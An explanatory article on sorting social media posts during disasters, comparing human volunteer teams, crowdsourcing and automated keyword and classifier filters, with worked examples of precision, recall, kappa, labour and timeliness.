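# Automated and manual triage of social media posts in disaster response: precision, labour and speed

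## What does triage of social media posts involve, and how is it judged?

Triage of social media posts is the sorting of posts by relevance, type and urgency during a disaster, so that emergency staff read the important ones first. In a flood, earthquake or storm, people post pleas for rescue, photographs of damaged roads, warnings, rumours, prayers, jokes and links to the news. A small part of this would help an emergency operations centre, the room or team from which a public authority directs the response. Agencies and researchers sort posts with human teams, with classifiers, which are programs that assign each post to a category, and more recently with large language models (LLMs), general text-processing AI models that can follow written instructions for sorting. These methods differ in how many useful posts they find, how much labour they take and how soon the result reaches someone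 who can use it.

Emergency agencies mostly want to learn from posts how bad things are and where. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 practitioners in the United States and Europe during 2022 for *Engage and Mobilize!*. Most of those who answered saw very high value in social media for judging a disaster's extent, analysing its impact and learning about other agencies. They valued it less for working out what victims need. Asked for the most critical barrier to using it in an operations centre, 36% chose a lack of staff or management support, and 29% chose unverified information.

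Snyder, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics*, interviewed 13 law enforcement and US Coast Guard staff familiar with SMART, a Purdue University program that filters and maps tweets. Five of the 13 said that posts were often more current than official sources, for example about blocked roads. But monitoring needs at least one dedicated person, and many of their agencies were already short of staff.

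One person can read only a small share of the messages sent during a disaster. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, first responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak, over 80% of them in Haitian Kreyòl, according to *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Those messages came from people asking for help, whereas social media streams contain far more irrelevant posts. In Twitter data from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, discussed in the review *Situational Awareness Extraction*, less than 3% of the collected posts concerned the disaster, and only 0.75% added to an understanding of the situation. At that rate, someone reading 10,000 posts would find about 75 useful ones.

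### From post to decision

A post passes through several steps before a decision, and a failure at any step can cause the post to be missed. Teams overlap and repeat the steps, but the order is roughly as follows.

Triage begins with collecting posts. Programs search by keyword, hashtag or place through the interfaces that platforms open to outside software, and people search by hand where a platform has no such interface. Both methods miss many posts. The responders whom Snyder and colleagues interviewed wanted to monitor Facebook, but its terms of service kept monitoring programs out, and SMART received only a small percentage of all tweets. Twitter, now X, has since restricted free data collection. The platform that is easiest to collect from may also be one that few residents use. *Social Media Analytics by Virtual Operations Support Teams in disaster management* (2022) reports that 8%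 of Germans used Twitter in 2021, against 38% who used Facebook. The paper studies a Virtual Operations Support Team (VOST), a group of trained volunteers who monitor and check social media remotely for an operations centre. The volunteers covered eight platforms by combining manual searches with software. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant posts and miss relevant ones. A search for "shoot" finds invitations to "shoot on over" for free pizza, and a search for "kill" misses "slaughter".

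The next step is to remove duplicates, since people repost dramatic messages many times. A program does this well when the copies are identical, but less well when three relatives describe the same stranded family in different words, and a person may have to notice that the address matches. Simple filtering of this kind greatly reduces the number of posts. *Detection of actionable tweets in crisis events* (Kruspe, Kersten and Klan, 2021) describes a data set that began as about 15 million tweets from around ten cities. Its creators kept only tweets with incident-related keywords and dropped redundant and textless ones, which left about 21,000 for people to label.

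A person or program must then judge whether each post is relevant. Kruspe and colleagues found that researchers use "related", "relevant" and "informative" inconsistently, and propose nested definitions. A related post mentions the event, a relevant post also contains actual information about it, and an informative post contains information that the particular user can use. A joke about the hurricane would be related but not relevant. Sarcasm and speculation make these judgements harder, and two human readers will not always agree.

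Sorting by type and urgency comes next, or happens at the same time. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) built a program that first keeps the informative messages, then tags them for eight kinds of actionable content, such as people in need or threats to the rescue effort. Human teams do much the same with a shared spreadsheet. The VOST volunteers rated each post high, medium or low according to its urgency and its importance to the decision-makers. A team leader then rated it again, because the right rating changes as the disaster develops.

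Location is often the hardest information to get from a post. Kruspe and colleagues cite a figure of fewer than 1% of tweets carrying coordinates. Snyder and colleagues put the share at 1% to 2%, rising to as much as 10% in a crisis, when people switch the feature on, though some users tag only their city or state. When a post has no coordinates, a program or a person has to find a place name in the text or recognise a building in a photograph. Researchers have given this step little attention. Lewis and colleagues surveyed 355 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 292 language-processing systems, of which 202 classified posts and 11 dealt with location.

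Verification means checking that a post is true, current and correctly located. It is separate from classification, since a program can correctly label a false rescue request as a rescue request. In *Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards*, a review of 250 studies, Gopal, Prabha and colleagues (2026) describe rumours and posts about similar disasters elsewhere as sources of confusion. Programs can help, for instance by searching for earlier copies of an image, but responders still rely on people. The responders Snyder and colleagues interviewed sent staff to the scene or telephoned the agency concerned, and almost none acted on a post alone. None could recall a wrong action that a post had caused, but many credited the rules that stopped them from acting on unconfirmed information, so we can infer little from this about how reliable the posts were.

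The last step is to pass the post to somebody who can act on it, because even a correct classification is useless if nobody reads it. During the 2021 flood in Wuppertal, Germany, a liaison officer in the operations centre took high-priority posts straight to the responsible decision-maker and passed on the others in periodic lists. Software can send an alert, but choosing the recipient requires knowing who is responsible for what at the time.

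### Actionable posts and situational awareness

The two routes in Wuppertal, immediate and periodic, reflect the distinction between actionable posts and posts that add to situational awareness. Situational awareness is a decision-maker's general picture of what is happening. The engineer Mica Endsley described it in 1988 as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting where they are heading. A post saying that the river has reached the market square adds to that picture even if nobody acts on it. An actionable post is one that a responder must react to or that a decision depends on, such as a rescue request with an address.

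Much of the earlier research on crisis posts aimed at a general picture of the situation. For *From situational awareness to actionability* (2018), Zade, Shah and colleagues interviewed and surveyed responders about what "actionable" meant to them. The answers varied, since a message that calls for action from one responder may be irrelevant to another. The researchers therefore framed the task as getting the right information to the right person at the right time. Respondents also considered information actionable if it helped solve a problem faster, even a potential one. The study concluded that all information is important but only some of it is actionable.

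Whether a post is actionable depends on who receives it. A report of a power cut is background to a boat crew but work for the electricity company, and the responders whom Snyder and colleagues interviewed passed such posts on to the utility after checking them. The posts about spontaneous volunteers that fill social media after a flood matter a good deal to volunteer coordinators but hardly at all to paramedics. False information can be actionable too. The Wuppertal volunteers gave every false report they found the highest priority, because someone in the operations centre might have to contradict it in public.

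The distinction between actionable information and the general picture is useful in triage because the consequences of error differ. Missing one of fifty posts about a flooded road barely changes the general picture, whereas missing the only post from a family on a roof may lead to deaths. In theory, the distinction does seem artificial, since a good general picture also leads to action. *Actionability in a Situation Awareness world* (2021) takes roughly this view and places actionable information inside Endsley's model of situation awareness instead of beside it.

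A tweet can be informative about a disaster without being actionable. In *Refining a Coding Scheme to Identify Actionable Information on Social Media*, Kropczynski, Grace and colleagues (2019) examined 3,926 tweets from six crises, all of which earlier annotators had marked as related and informative. They looked for the information an emergency dispatcher asks a caller for: where, what, whether there are weapons, when, who and why. About 78% of the tweets included something about where and 88% something about what. But "where" was frequently a state, region or town, and "what" often just restated the topic. Very few tweets contained enough information to send a crew anywhere.

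They then tightened the definitions and tried them on a sample of 200 tweets that had already passed as informative. It contained 19 street addresses and only 10 requests for assistance (5%), while 143 tweets had general emergency words such as "flood" or "shooting". The sample is small and two of the six crises were a bombing and a shooting, so the exact proportions will not carry over to a flood. Even so, a high score for finding informative posts is little evidence that a system can find rescue requests. Some later test collections label the two separately, including TREC Incident Streams, which marks each tweet's type, priority and actionability.

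### Counting what a filter finds and misses

Once an agency has said which kind of post it wants, it can measure how well a person or program finds such posts. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive and 20 are rescue requests. A filter selects 40 posts, and 15 of those are rescue requests.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue requests | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Other posts | 25 | 955 | 980 |
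| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming posts that are of the wanted kind, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of selected posts that are of the wanted kind, here 15 of 40, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of wanted posts that the filter selected, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Low precision wastes the time of whoever reads the selected posts, and low recall leaves stranded people waiting for rescue.

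F1 combines the two in a single score between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.375 × 0.75 ÷ 1.125 = 0.5

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the filter classified correctly, is much higher. The filter was right about 15 rescue requests and 955 other posts, which makes 97%. But a filter that selected nothing would be right about all 980 other posts and score 98%, despite missing all 20 rescue requests. Accuracy can mislead in this way whenever the wanted posts are rare, so precision and recall for those posts are better measures.

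F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, which an agency has no particular reason to do. Suppose another filter selects 20 posts, of which 10 are rescue requests. Its precision and recall are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.5, the same as the earlier filter's. It misses ten requests where the earlier filter missed five, but it selects 15 fewer irrelevant posts. Most rescue coordinators would presumably prefer the earlier filter, despite the extra reading.

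Precision also depends on the base rate, which varies between disasters and from hour to hour. The original filter finds 75% of rescue requests and wrongly selects about 2.6% of other posts. If the 20 requests were among 10,000 posts, the same filter would still find 15 of them, but it would also select about 255 irrelevant posts, and its precision would fall from 37.5% to under 6%. Precision measured on a test set rich in rescue requests will therefore overstate a system's precision on a raw stream.

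Recall is harder to measure in the field than precision. Reading the 40 selected posts is enough to work out precision, but to learn that the filter missed five requests, someone has to read the 960 posts it rejected, or at least a good sample of them. Even then, the result covers only the posts that the team collected, which excludes pleas in closed Facebook groups.

### Labour and timeliness

Labour here means person-hours per useful post, which is the total working time divided by the number of wanted posts found. If a reader needs half a minute per post, reading all 1,000 takes 8 hours and 20 minutes and yields 20 rescue requests, or 25 minutes of work for each. Reading only the 40 posts the filter selects takes 20 minutes and yields 15 requests, or 80 seconds for each. In both cases, the reading time per useful post is the time for one post divided by precision, which equals the base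 rate when there is no filter. Even a mediocre filter can therefore save a lot of work when useful posts are rare.

The saving comes with five missed requests, so a figure for labour means little without the recall. A full count of labour also includes the time people spend choosing keywords, labelling examples, supervising the program and verifying what it selects. Verification can easily take longer than the reading, since a telephone call to confirm an address takes more than half a minute.

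Timeliness is the time from posting to the moment a decision-maker has the information, so the speed of the classifier is only one part of it. Suppose a post goes up at 20:00 and the team's software collects it at 20:02. It waits unread until 20:25, a volunteer confirms it by 20:35, and the liaison officer delivers it at 20:40. A program that classifies posts instantly would remove the 23-minute wait but not the other 17 minutes.

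Delays grow quickly once posts arrive faster than people can read them. A reader who spends half a minute on each post gets through 120 an hour, so a stream like Haiti's 5,000 messages an hour would need 42 people reading without a break to keep the queue from growing. With fewer readers, the average delay is misleading because posts at the back of the queue may wait for hours.

Published claims about speed do not always refer to how old posts are when decision-makers receive them. For example, several SMART users told Snyder and colleagues that the program had sped up their decisions by as much as 15 to 20 minutes during large events and severe weather. That is the users' own estimate of the time saved compared with working without the program.

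## How do human teams filter posts, at what cost and how reliably?

There are two main ways to sort posts by hand: a small trained team works for one operations centre, or a large crowd of online volunteers divides up a stream of posts. Most of what we know about the cost and reliability of either method comes from a handful of deployments, usually described by people who had helped to run them.

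### A trained team in Wuppertal

Extreme rain flooded parts of western Germany in July 2021 and killed 184 people. In Wuppertal, a city of about 360,000, the fire department and other agencies opened an operations centre at 17:00 on 14 July. At 20:32 the centre called in the VOST of the Federal Agency for Technical Relief, a government body that relies mainly on volunteers. The team's 46 members work online from all over Germany. Authorities had requested its help more than 45 times since 2017. In Wuppertal, 22 analysts took part, and they finished at 02:30 on 16 July, 30 hours after the call.

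The operations centre had therefore been working for three and a half hours before the team started. About three hours after the call, two dams began to overflow uncontrollably, and at 00:38 the city sounded its sirens. Calling the team earlier would have saved far more time than reading posts faster.

The decision-makers and the team's liaison officer agreed on five things to look for: damage and the state of the flood, people in danger, material for public communication (including rumours to correct), the emotional needs of residents, and residents organising their own help. Analysts searched by hand and with ScatterBlogs, a program that also estimates where a tweet comes from. They entered the posts they judged relevant in a shared file, where an analyst and then a team leader gave each one a priority.

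The final file held 536 items, including 300 from Twitter and 42 web pages. *Social Media Analytics by Virtual Operations Support Teams in disaster management* merges the analysts' labels into 23 categories and averages the priorities, counting high as 3 and low as 1. The table shows the five largest categories and three smaller ones that matter for safety.

| Category | Posts | Average priority |
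|---|---|---|
| Residents organising help | 64 | 2.03 |
| Level of the river | 55 | 2.18 |
| Warnings | 55 | 2.07 |
| Flooded roads | 54 | 2.43 |
| Power cuts | 50 | 1.92 |
| Dangers | 29 | 2.79 |
| False information | 22 | 3.00 |
| Requests for help | 4 | 3.00 |

Only four posts asked for help, while Wuppertal received 4,973 emergency calls within 24 hours. Many of the calls will have been about flooded cellars rather than people in danger, and the four people who posted may have phoned as well. Still, the comparison suggests that people in trouble mostly phoned for help in a city where the telephones still worked. They could behave quite differently in a disaster that cuts off or overloads the emergency lines.

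The team contributed mainly to the general picture of the situation and to public communication. On the evening of 15 July, for example, a video appeared that supposedly showed the Wuppertal dam bursting but actually showed an opencast mine 120 kilometres away. People shared it widely on four platforms. It could have made residents flee into danger, so the operations centre needed to know about it even though nobody in the video needed rescuing.

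The decision-makers valued the work. In January 2022 the researchers surveyed all nine who had used the team's information, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 4.78 to the statement that it had expanded their awareness of the situation, 4.33 to the statement that it had helped them make better decisions, and 3.89 to the statement that it had led to faster decisions. They gave these opinions six months later about a team they had worked with, and the lead researcher volunteers in that team. Nobody timed the decisions or compared them with those of an operations centre that had no such team. The lower score for speed is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that the respondents did not simply praise everything.

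The paper doesn't report working hours. If all 22 analysts had worked the full 30 hours, the total would have been 660 person-hours, or about 1.2 hours for each item they kept. The true figure must be well below that, since the analysts needed sleep and presumably worked in shifts over the two nights. If each analyst worked ten hours, the total was 220 person-hours, or about 25 minutes per item. This time also covered searching eight platforms, checking posts, locating them and preparing reports, so we cannot compare it directly with the half-minute a reader might need to sort one post.

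We cannot calculate the team's recall because the file contains only the posts the analysts kept. A second person's rating gives some check on those posts but none on posts outside the file.

The priorities may also be skewed. Videos received an average priority of 2.25, images 2.09 and plain text 1.90. Videos may have shown more serious things or just made a stronger impression, and the researchers suggest studying why analysts rated them as they did. *Virtual Operations Support Teams in Disaster Management* (Fathi, 2023) reports an experiment in which digital volunteers and emergency managers worked through an imaginary epidemic in three countries. Volunteers who noticed that their data were biased still failed to correct them and passed the biased results on to the managers, who based their decisions on them.

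Organising volunteers also takes effort. During an earlier two-day deployment with 20 volunteers, Fathi found that groups of eight to ten worked well for analysing posts, mapping and verification, but group leaders had to keep forming temporary groups as new tasks came in. The volunteers used software throughout but didn't trust its analysis or results, and often found it hard to understand.

A VOST can serve only a few operations centres at once. The 2021 floods struck many districts on the same night, and the Wuppertal researchers concluded that a VOST has too few people to supply all the affected centres at the same time. Human teams are therefore likely to be scarcest in the largest disasters.

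### Crowds of volunteers in Pakistan and the Philippines

Crowds offer a way round that shortage, since thousands of people can tag posts from home with little training. An early test came after the September 2013 earthquake in south-western Pakistan, when the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) asked for help from the Digital Humanitarian Network, a consortium through which relief agencies could call on volunteer groups. One of these groups, the Standby Volunteer Task Force, worked with the Qatar Computing Research Institute to try out MicroMappers, an unfinished web tool that showed volunteers one tweet at a time to categorise with a click.

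Patrick Meier, who helped to organise the test, described the results on his blog, iRevolutions. In about 40 hours, 109 volunteers tagged just over 30,000 tweets from the first 36 hours after the earthquake and marked 177 as reporting needs or damage to infrastructure. The Standby Volunteer Task Force reviewed those 177 and concluded that none was informative or actionable. The volunteers also looked at about 350 pictures, none of which showed damage.

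The main cause was that there were probably very few relevant posts to find. The earthquake hit a remote area where few people used Twitter, so hardly anyone there posted about needs or damage. Meier contrasted this with a similar operation in the Philippines after Typhoon Pablo, about nine months earlier.

Poor filtering created much more work than necessary. The organisers had collected tweets with about half a dozen hashtags, some as broad as #Pakistan, and had not restricted them by location. They also left in the retweets, which Meier estimated at two-thirds of the 30,000 tweets. Removing them would have lost no information. Meier called this a major mistake and explained that the team had concentrated on testing the tagging tool and neglected preparing the tweets.

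If all 177 tags were wrong, the volunteers wrongly marked only about 0.6% of the tweets, which would be a low error rate in most tasks. But there was so little to find that these errors made up the whole list. Precision was 0%, and more careful tagging could not have raised it much.

The review covered only the tweets that volunteers had marked, so it does not prove that the 30,000 tweets contained nothing useful. Most volunteers read English, and they tagged roughly 1,000 tweets as "not English". Meier thought that 70% to 80% of those were retweets, which would leave 200 to 300 original tweets that nobody had assessed. One would expect residents to plead for help in local languages. Meier planned a translation tool for later deployments.

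The volunteers' time is harder to estimate because people in a crowd come and go. Reviewing 30,000 tweets would take about 83 hours at 10 seconds each, or 250 hours at 30 seconds each. Some volunteers also waited more than 20 seconds for the next tweet to load. Their work produced no useful posts, so the labour per useful post cannot be calculated.

The operation after Typhoon Pablo in December 2012 shows what a crowd can do in better conditions. OCHA asked the Digital Humanitarian Network for pictures and videos of damage tweeted on 4 and 5 December, labelled by place, time and category, by 05:00 Geneva time the next morning. According to the Standby Task Force, its volunteers and others from Humanity Road worked through more than 20,000 tweets in about ten hours and delivered 138 carefully annotated tweets at 04:55.

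Preparation was much better than in Pakistan. For its share of the work, the Standby Task Force used hashtags that the Philippine government had endorsed. Programs removed all retweets, as well as all tweets without links, since the request was for pictures and videos. Workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small online jobs, then checked where the links led. This step worked for only about two-thirds of the tweets, and the organisers ran another method alongside it in case one failed.

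The 138 selected tweets were about 0.7% of those analysed, close to the 0.75% of Hurricane Sandy tweets that added to an understanding of the situation. OCHA used the 138 tweets to produce a situation report and a map. The Standby Task Force's *How the UN Used Social Media in Response to Typhoon Pablo (Updated)* describes the map as the first official UN crisis map drawn entirely from social media, and adds that the Philippine government also used the information. The earliest tweets were more than a day old by then, which is acceptable for mapping damaged houses but far too slow for a rescue.

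When Typhoon Ruby struck the Philippines in 2014, about 700 volunteers made 50,394 clicks on tweets, as Meier reported on iRevolutions. At least three people looked at each tweet, so the clicks covered at most about 16,800 tweets. Under 5% of the tweets fell into the three categories the volunteers mainly sought, though more than 20% were informative in some other way.

The Digital Humanitarian Network announced in late 2019 that it would no longer activate response teams, saying that relief organisations could now use modern tools themselves. However, agencies may not have taken over the work of reading posts.

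### What agencies do now

The survey and interviews by Purohit and colleagues suggest that most agencies use social media regularly but monitor it only occasionally. More than 75% of respondents said their agency used it daily or weekly. The most common purpose, given in about a third of the answers, was to inform the public. About 24% mentioned monitoring during particular incidents, and fewer than 20% mentioned continuous monitoring.

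The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of staff. More than 60% of the answers about job roles described people doing several jobs at once, and someone who is also responsible for planning and training can hardly watch a stream of posts all day. But 67% of German adults expected authorities to monitor social media in a disaster, and 47% expected a response within an hour, according to a representative 2017 survey cited in the Wuppertal paper.

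Agencies often fill the gap with volunteers they already know. In Portugal, a VOST worked with local and national agencies during the 2022 fire season, and it helped locate requests for help on social media after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. In the United States, members of a Community Emergency Response Team (CERT), which trains local residents to assist the emergency services, gathered and checked posts during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. Some agencies do the work themselves. One county emergency manager described writing back to people who had asked for help without saying where they were, but said that some people did not want to give their details to the government.

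Respondents volunteered through professional networks, and 36% of them worked in Portugal, which has an unusually active VOST. The figures therefore probably overstate how much a typical agency uses social media and works with such teams. The survey closed in September 2022, before LLMs came into general use, so it doesn't show how many agencies have since automated some of the reading.

### How far people agree about the same post

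Two people reading the same post often put it in different categories. Researchers measure this by giving the same posts to several people and counting how often their labels match. Like accuracy, the percentage of matching labels can mislead when the posts a team is looking for are rare.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

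kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people read 1,000 posts and each marks 20 as rescue requests, but only 10 of those are the same posts. They agree on those 10 and on 970 others, or 98% of the total. By chance alone they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. This reflects their reliability better than 98% does, since each reader confirmed only half of the other's rescue requests. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more readers.

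*HumAID* (2021) is a large collection of labelled tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, put each tweet into one of 11 categories. Applicants had to label at least six out of ten test tweets correctly. Each batch of 30 tweets also contained ten that experts had already labelled, and the system automatically approved a worker's batch if at least seven of those ten were right. Despite these checks, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.55, ranging from 0.47 for floods in Sri Lanka to 0.65 for an earthquake in Ecuador. On average, any two workers gave the same label 64% of the time.

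Other data sets show higher agreement. In *Identifying Relevant Messages in a Twitter-based Citizen Channel for Natural Disaster Situations* (2015), the raters agreed on 74.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.645. Three annotators who assigned categories to disaster tweets for *ADSumm* (2024) reached 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the disaster. For *MASH* (2025), a collection of hurricane posts from several platforms, kappa was consistently near or above 0.8.

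This does not show that people have become better at reading posts, because the tasks differ in the number and clarity of the categories and in who does the labelling. Three annotators who have agreed on a list of categories together will agree on more labels than strangers working from written instructions. The samples can also be small. *DisImpact* (2026) reports high agreement among its annotators, measured on 50 shared posts for each combination of disaster and platform. If 2% of posts were rescue requests, a sample of 50 would contain about one. High overall agreement is therefore very weak evidence that people agree on the rare posts that matter most.

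Even experienced people disagree about what counts as an emergency. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces*, Ara, Salemi and colleagues (2024) gave emergency professionals and CERT volunteers sets of 1,000 tweets from Hurricane Ian and asked which ones concerned vehicles or damaged infrastructure. The volunteers' errors came mainly from irrelevant tweets that contained words like "cars" or "bridges" and from tweets that had none of the obvious words and made sense only to someone who knew how the agencies worked. One professional pointed out that a driver stuck in high water is certainly in trouble but may not be an emergency for anyone else.

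The researchers then tested three screen designs on 13 volunteers. One highlighted relevant words, and another warned of likely confusions and supplied the missing context. Accuracy was nearly identical with these two. The volunteers worked fastest with the highlighting but believed the design with context had helped them most. Users' opinions of a tool are thus a weak guide to how well they sort with it, which is another reason to be cautious about the Wuppertal ratings.

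### Asking three people instead of one

Teams usually guard against individual errors by showing each post to several people. Meier explained in a November 2013 National Geographic interview, *Scanning Social Media to Improve Typhoon Haiyan Relief Efforts*, that MicroMappers passed on a tweet only if three volunteers had tagged it the same way. AIDR, a program that learns to sort tweets from volunteers' tags, also learned only from tweets on which three people agreed, as Meier noted on iRevolutions. In Pakistan the organisers had dropped the three-tag requirement because there were so many tweets. HumAID requires only two out of three people to agree.

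The choice of rule greatly affects precision and recall. Suppose that 10,000 posts contain 20 rescue requests, and that each volunteer recognises 80% of the requests and wrongly tags 1% of the other posts. If the volunteers err independently, the results are roughly as follows.

| A post is kept if | Requests kept, out of 20 | Other posts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only reader tags it | 16 | 100 | 14% |
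| any of three readers tags it | 20 | 296 | 6% |
| two of three readers tag it | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| all three readers tag it | 10 | 0 | almost 100% |

Requiring all three readers to agree removes nearly every false alarm but also loses half of the rescue requests. That may be a good choice for training a program on clean examples, where losing an example matters little, but it is a terrible one for finding people stranded on roofs. Requiring only two of the three to agree produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer rescue requests than relying on a single reader.

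At half a minute per post, one reading of 10,000 posts takes about 83 hours and three readings take 250. Real volunteers don't err independently, since a confusing post tends to confuse everybody, so a majority vote would gain less than the table suggests and a unanimity rule would lose fewer requests. It might take less labour to have one person read everything and a second person read only what the first one tagged. This removes false alarms with little extra work, though it cannot recover the requests that the first reader missed.

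### Forgetting and fatigue

Some errors come from the order in which people see the posts. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, distinguish mistakes from slips. A mistake happens when the reader has not properly learned what a category means. In a slip, the reader knows the category but doesn't think of it at that moment, perhaps because the last dozen posts all belonged to other categories.

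In an experiment designed to detect slips, online workers sorted a short series of hurricane tweets into categories. Tweets about affected individuals appeared twice near the start and once more at the end, after a long run of other tweets. The error rate was 32% on the first of these tweets, 18% on the second and 48% on the last. The difference between the last rate and the earlier ones was statistically significant (p = 0.03, 44 usable responses). When the same kind of tweet appeared at regular intervals, error rates had no clear trend.

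The researchers had also asked three graduate students, all used to this kind of work, to label a stream of 800 tweets. The students too became less likely to recognise a category the longer it had been since they last saw it, although long gaps were rare in the data. Two of them agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.82), but the third agreed much less with either (0.48 and 0.46). One person can therefore cause most of the disagreement in a team of three, and an average kappa would not show this.

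These experiments were small, and neither used rescue requests as the target. But if the effect is real, it should be worst for rescue requests, because they are so rare. With 20 requests in 10,000 posts, a person who reads 120 posts an hour will see one about every four hours, and may spend the whole shift until then on prayers, news links and posts about flooded streets. Pandey and colleagues recommend arranging the posts so that people regularly see examples of each category. An agency could do something similar by adding known rescue requests to the queue, which would also show how many of them its readers miss.

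Fatigue probably leads to more errors. Pandey and colleagues discuss workload, stress and declining attention over time as causes of error, and suggest breaks and limits on the amount of work. They left these factors out of their experiments, so their results don't show how many posts tired volunteers miss. Volunteers in a real disaster also look at distressing pictures, often alone at home, which the Wuppertal researchers mention as a psychological burden.

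### Human labels as the yardstick for machines

These errors also matter for automatic systems, because researchers score a classifier by comparing its answers with human labels. If a label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error. Pandey and colleagues warn that "blind confidence in human annotation as a gold standard is gravely erroneous".

Suppose 1,000 posts contain 20 real rescue requests. The people who label them find 16, miss four and wrongly mark four other posts. A perfect classifier would select all 20 real requests, but because only 16 are labelled as requests, its measured precision and recall would both be 80%, and its F1 would be 0.8. A classifier that repeated the labellers' errors would score 1.0. An F1 of 0.8 could therefore reflect errors in the classifier or in the labels, and experts would have to recheck the posts where the two disagree to find out which.

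Treating the human majority's labels as correct also makes it hard to show that a machine is better than people. For MASH, the labels from a language model that can also process images agreed with the human majority at a kappa above 0.8, about as closely as the human annotators agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model could replace one of those annotators. It can't show whether the model was more accurate than they were, because any post that the model labelled correctly and the majority labelled wrongly counts as a model error.

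Test datasets often leave out the posts that people cannot agree on. HumAID sampled 109,612 tweets for labelling but kept only the 77,196 (about 70%) on which enough workers agreed. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but the other 30% are presumably the ambiguous tweets, which an operations centre also has to deal with. A classifier will therefore probably score higher on the remaining tweets than it would on everything that comes in.

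The label categories also limit what a score can mean, because a program could reproduce HumAID's labels perfectly and still be unable to pick out a family that needs a boat. One HumAID category covers requests for food, water, money, medical supplies and other urgent needs. Another combines rescues with volunteering and donations, so a tweet about people being taken to safety gets the same label as one about a fundraising drive.

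## How do automatic systems sort posts?

Automatic systems match words, learn from labelled examples or follow written instructions. Most modern systems still begin with a keyword search, even if they then use a newer method. The three methods would handle this invented flood post differently: "Water at second floor, 3 people, Elm St 14, phones dead". A dispatcher would recognise it as a rescue request, even though it has no hashtag or town name, doesn't contain the word "flood" or "help", and makes no explicit request.

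### Keyword and place filters

A keyword filter keeps posts that contain a word from a list, and often drops posts that contain a word from a second list. Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026), in *CrisiSense-RAG*, started from about 24 million tweets about Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017. They removed retweets (57% of the total), kept tweets with words such as "flood" or "rescue", and dropped those with words such as "spotify" or "music". They also removed tweets with too many hashtags or links. This left 458,453 tweets, about 1.9% of the original set. The Elm Street post contains neither "flood" nor "rescue". Adding "water" to the list would catch it, but would also catch posts about bottled water.

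A place filter keeps posts whose coordinates fall inside a chosen area. It would keep the Elm Street post if the writer had switched on location sharing, which few people do.

Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *CrisisLex*, tested keyword and location filters on six disasters from 2012 and 2013. On average, 85% of the tweets from keyword searches concerned the disaster, compared with only 12% of the tweets sent from inside the affected area. But the keywords matched just 33% of the disaster-related tweets from that area, and only 18% in the Queensland floods. The 33% is the more worrying figure because people in the affected area may need rescuing, and people caught in a flood have little reason to name it in their tweets. The figure doesn't show how many pleas for help the keywords missed, because the researchers also counted expressions of sympathy as related to the disaster. They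 then built a list of words that recur across many crises, which found considerably more of the related tweets.

Broader keywords let in irrelevant tweets, as the hashtag #Pakistan did for MicroMappers. *A Pipeline for Post-Crisis Twitter Data Acquisition* (2018) describes the same problem with searches for "las vegas" after the 2017 shooting there, and notes that precision then declines over time. No later program or person will see the posts that a filter drops.

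### Classifiers trained during the disaster

AIDR, the program that learned from volunteers' tags, was an early attempt to sort posts by more than keywords. Imran, Castillo and colleagues (*AIDR*, 2014) designed it around their earlier finding that a classifier trained on one disaster becomes much less accurate in another, even a similar one. AIDR therefore trains a new classifier for each disaster.

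1. An operator enters keywords or marks a region, and the program collects matching tweets.
2. The program selects a small share of them for people to label, choosing those that should improve the classifier most. In systems of this kind, these are often the posts the classifier is least sure about.
3. Volunteers put each selected tweet into a category that the operator has defined, such as "needs" or "infrastructure damage".
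4. The program splits the labelled tweets into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and learns which of them go with which category.
5. It then categorises new tweets as they arrive and gives each one a score.
6. It sends more tweets to the volunteers and updates the classifier with their labels.

Meier wrote on iRevolutions that tagging could start after 20 labelled tweets, though more would improve accuracy. In the test after the 2013 Pakistan earthquake, volunteers labelled about 1,000 tweets in roughly six hours and marked about 200 as informative. That is a far higher share than the MicroMappers volunteers found, presumably because "informative" also covered tweets about casualties and offers of donations.

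Rare categories are harder to learn. If 10,000 posts contain 20 rescue requests, a random 1,000 of them will contain about two, far too few to train on. Selecting posts carefully helps, but the program cannot easily select good examples of a category when it has had almost none to train on.

A typical classifier of this kind adds up a weight for each word and word pair. Suppose the total for "rescue request" starts at −3, because such requests are rare, and that the labelled tweets have produced weights of 0.9 for "water", 1.2 for "3 people" and 0.4 for "second floor". The total for the Elm Street post is −0.5. A standard formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

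score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

The word "trapped", with a weight of 2, would have raised the score to 0.82. "Elm" adds nothing because no labelled tweet contained it. Worse, "3 people" and "dead" make the tweet look like a report of three deaths. The pair "phones dead" could correct this only if volunteers had already labelled tweets that contained it.

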